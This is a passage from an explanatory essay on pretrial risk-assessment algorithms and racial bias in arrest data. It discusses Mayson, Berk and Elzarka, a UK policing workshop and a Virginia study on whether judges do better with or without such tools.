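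The argument depends on how much distortion is acceptable. For violent crime, estimates for Black and White Americans range from moderate over-arrest to moderate under-arrest, depending on the source and the crimes counted. A strict reader of Mayson could conclude that this uncertainty rules out detention based on violence scores. Someone else could accept a rough measure if the danger was serious enough, but would then have to explain why the person detained should bear the consequences of its errors.

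Where the data are fair enough to use, Mayson would have courts respond to high risk with support whenever possible. This would also reduce the harm from false 1s, since an unnecessary offer of help hurts a defendant much less than an unnecessary month in jail. It would do less for people with false 0s, who might miss help they need.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar suggestion from a UK workshop on uses of AI in policing, attended by 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics. All four groups that rated individual risk assessment called it an unacceptable risk, and two other groups gave no rating. Participants objected to the idea itself but were more open to asking what would help a person not to re-offend. The organisers recruited mainly through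 a network working on racial disparities, so the result doesn't show what police or the public in general think.

### Would judges do better without the tools?

Rejecting a tool doesn't remove arrest records from the decision. Berk and Elzarka therefore argue that courts should compare algorithms with current practice, not a perfect tool. They cite research in which statistical methods predicted more accurately than people. They also describe an earlier tool that justified much lighter probation supervision for low-risk people, who were disproportionately African American.

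Some researchers count arrests for violent crimes among released defendants as evidence of mistakes in current practice. Some of these releases may have been mistakes, but a judge who reasonably releases defendants with a 10% risk of rearrest will sometimes see one arrested again. And if researchers score both the judge and the algorithm against new arrests, the comparison shows only which is better at predicting arrests.

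Mayson agrees with Berk and Elzarka that returning to unaided judges is no solution. She sees every reason to expect as much racial inequality in judges' predictions, and calls human judgment a cloudier mirror than an algorithm. A judge deciding B's next case would see the same record as the PSA, which would not show the unsolved robbery. The judge might know that police in B's neighbourhood solve few robberies, but would have no reliable way to use that to estimate B's risk.

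Introducing a tool may also change less than either side expects. Zilka and colleagues cite a study of Virginia in which judges' adoption of a risk tool did not change incarceration or crime rates, and there was no evidence that it changed racial disparities in sentencing. Nobody knows how much attention those judges paid to the scores. If they largely ignored them, the study gives little information about what a better label would achieve.
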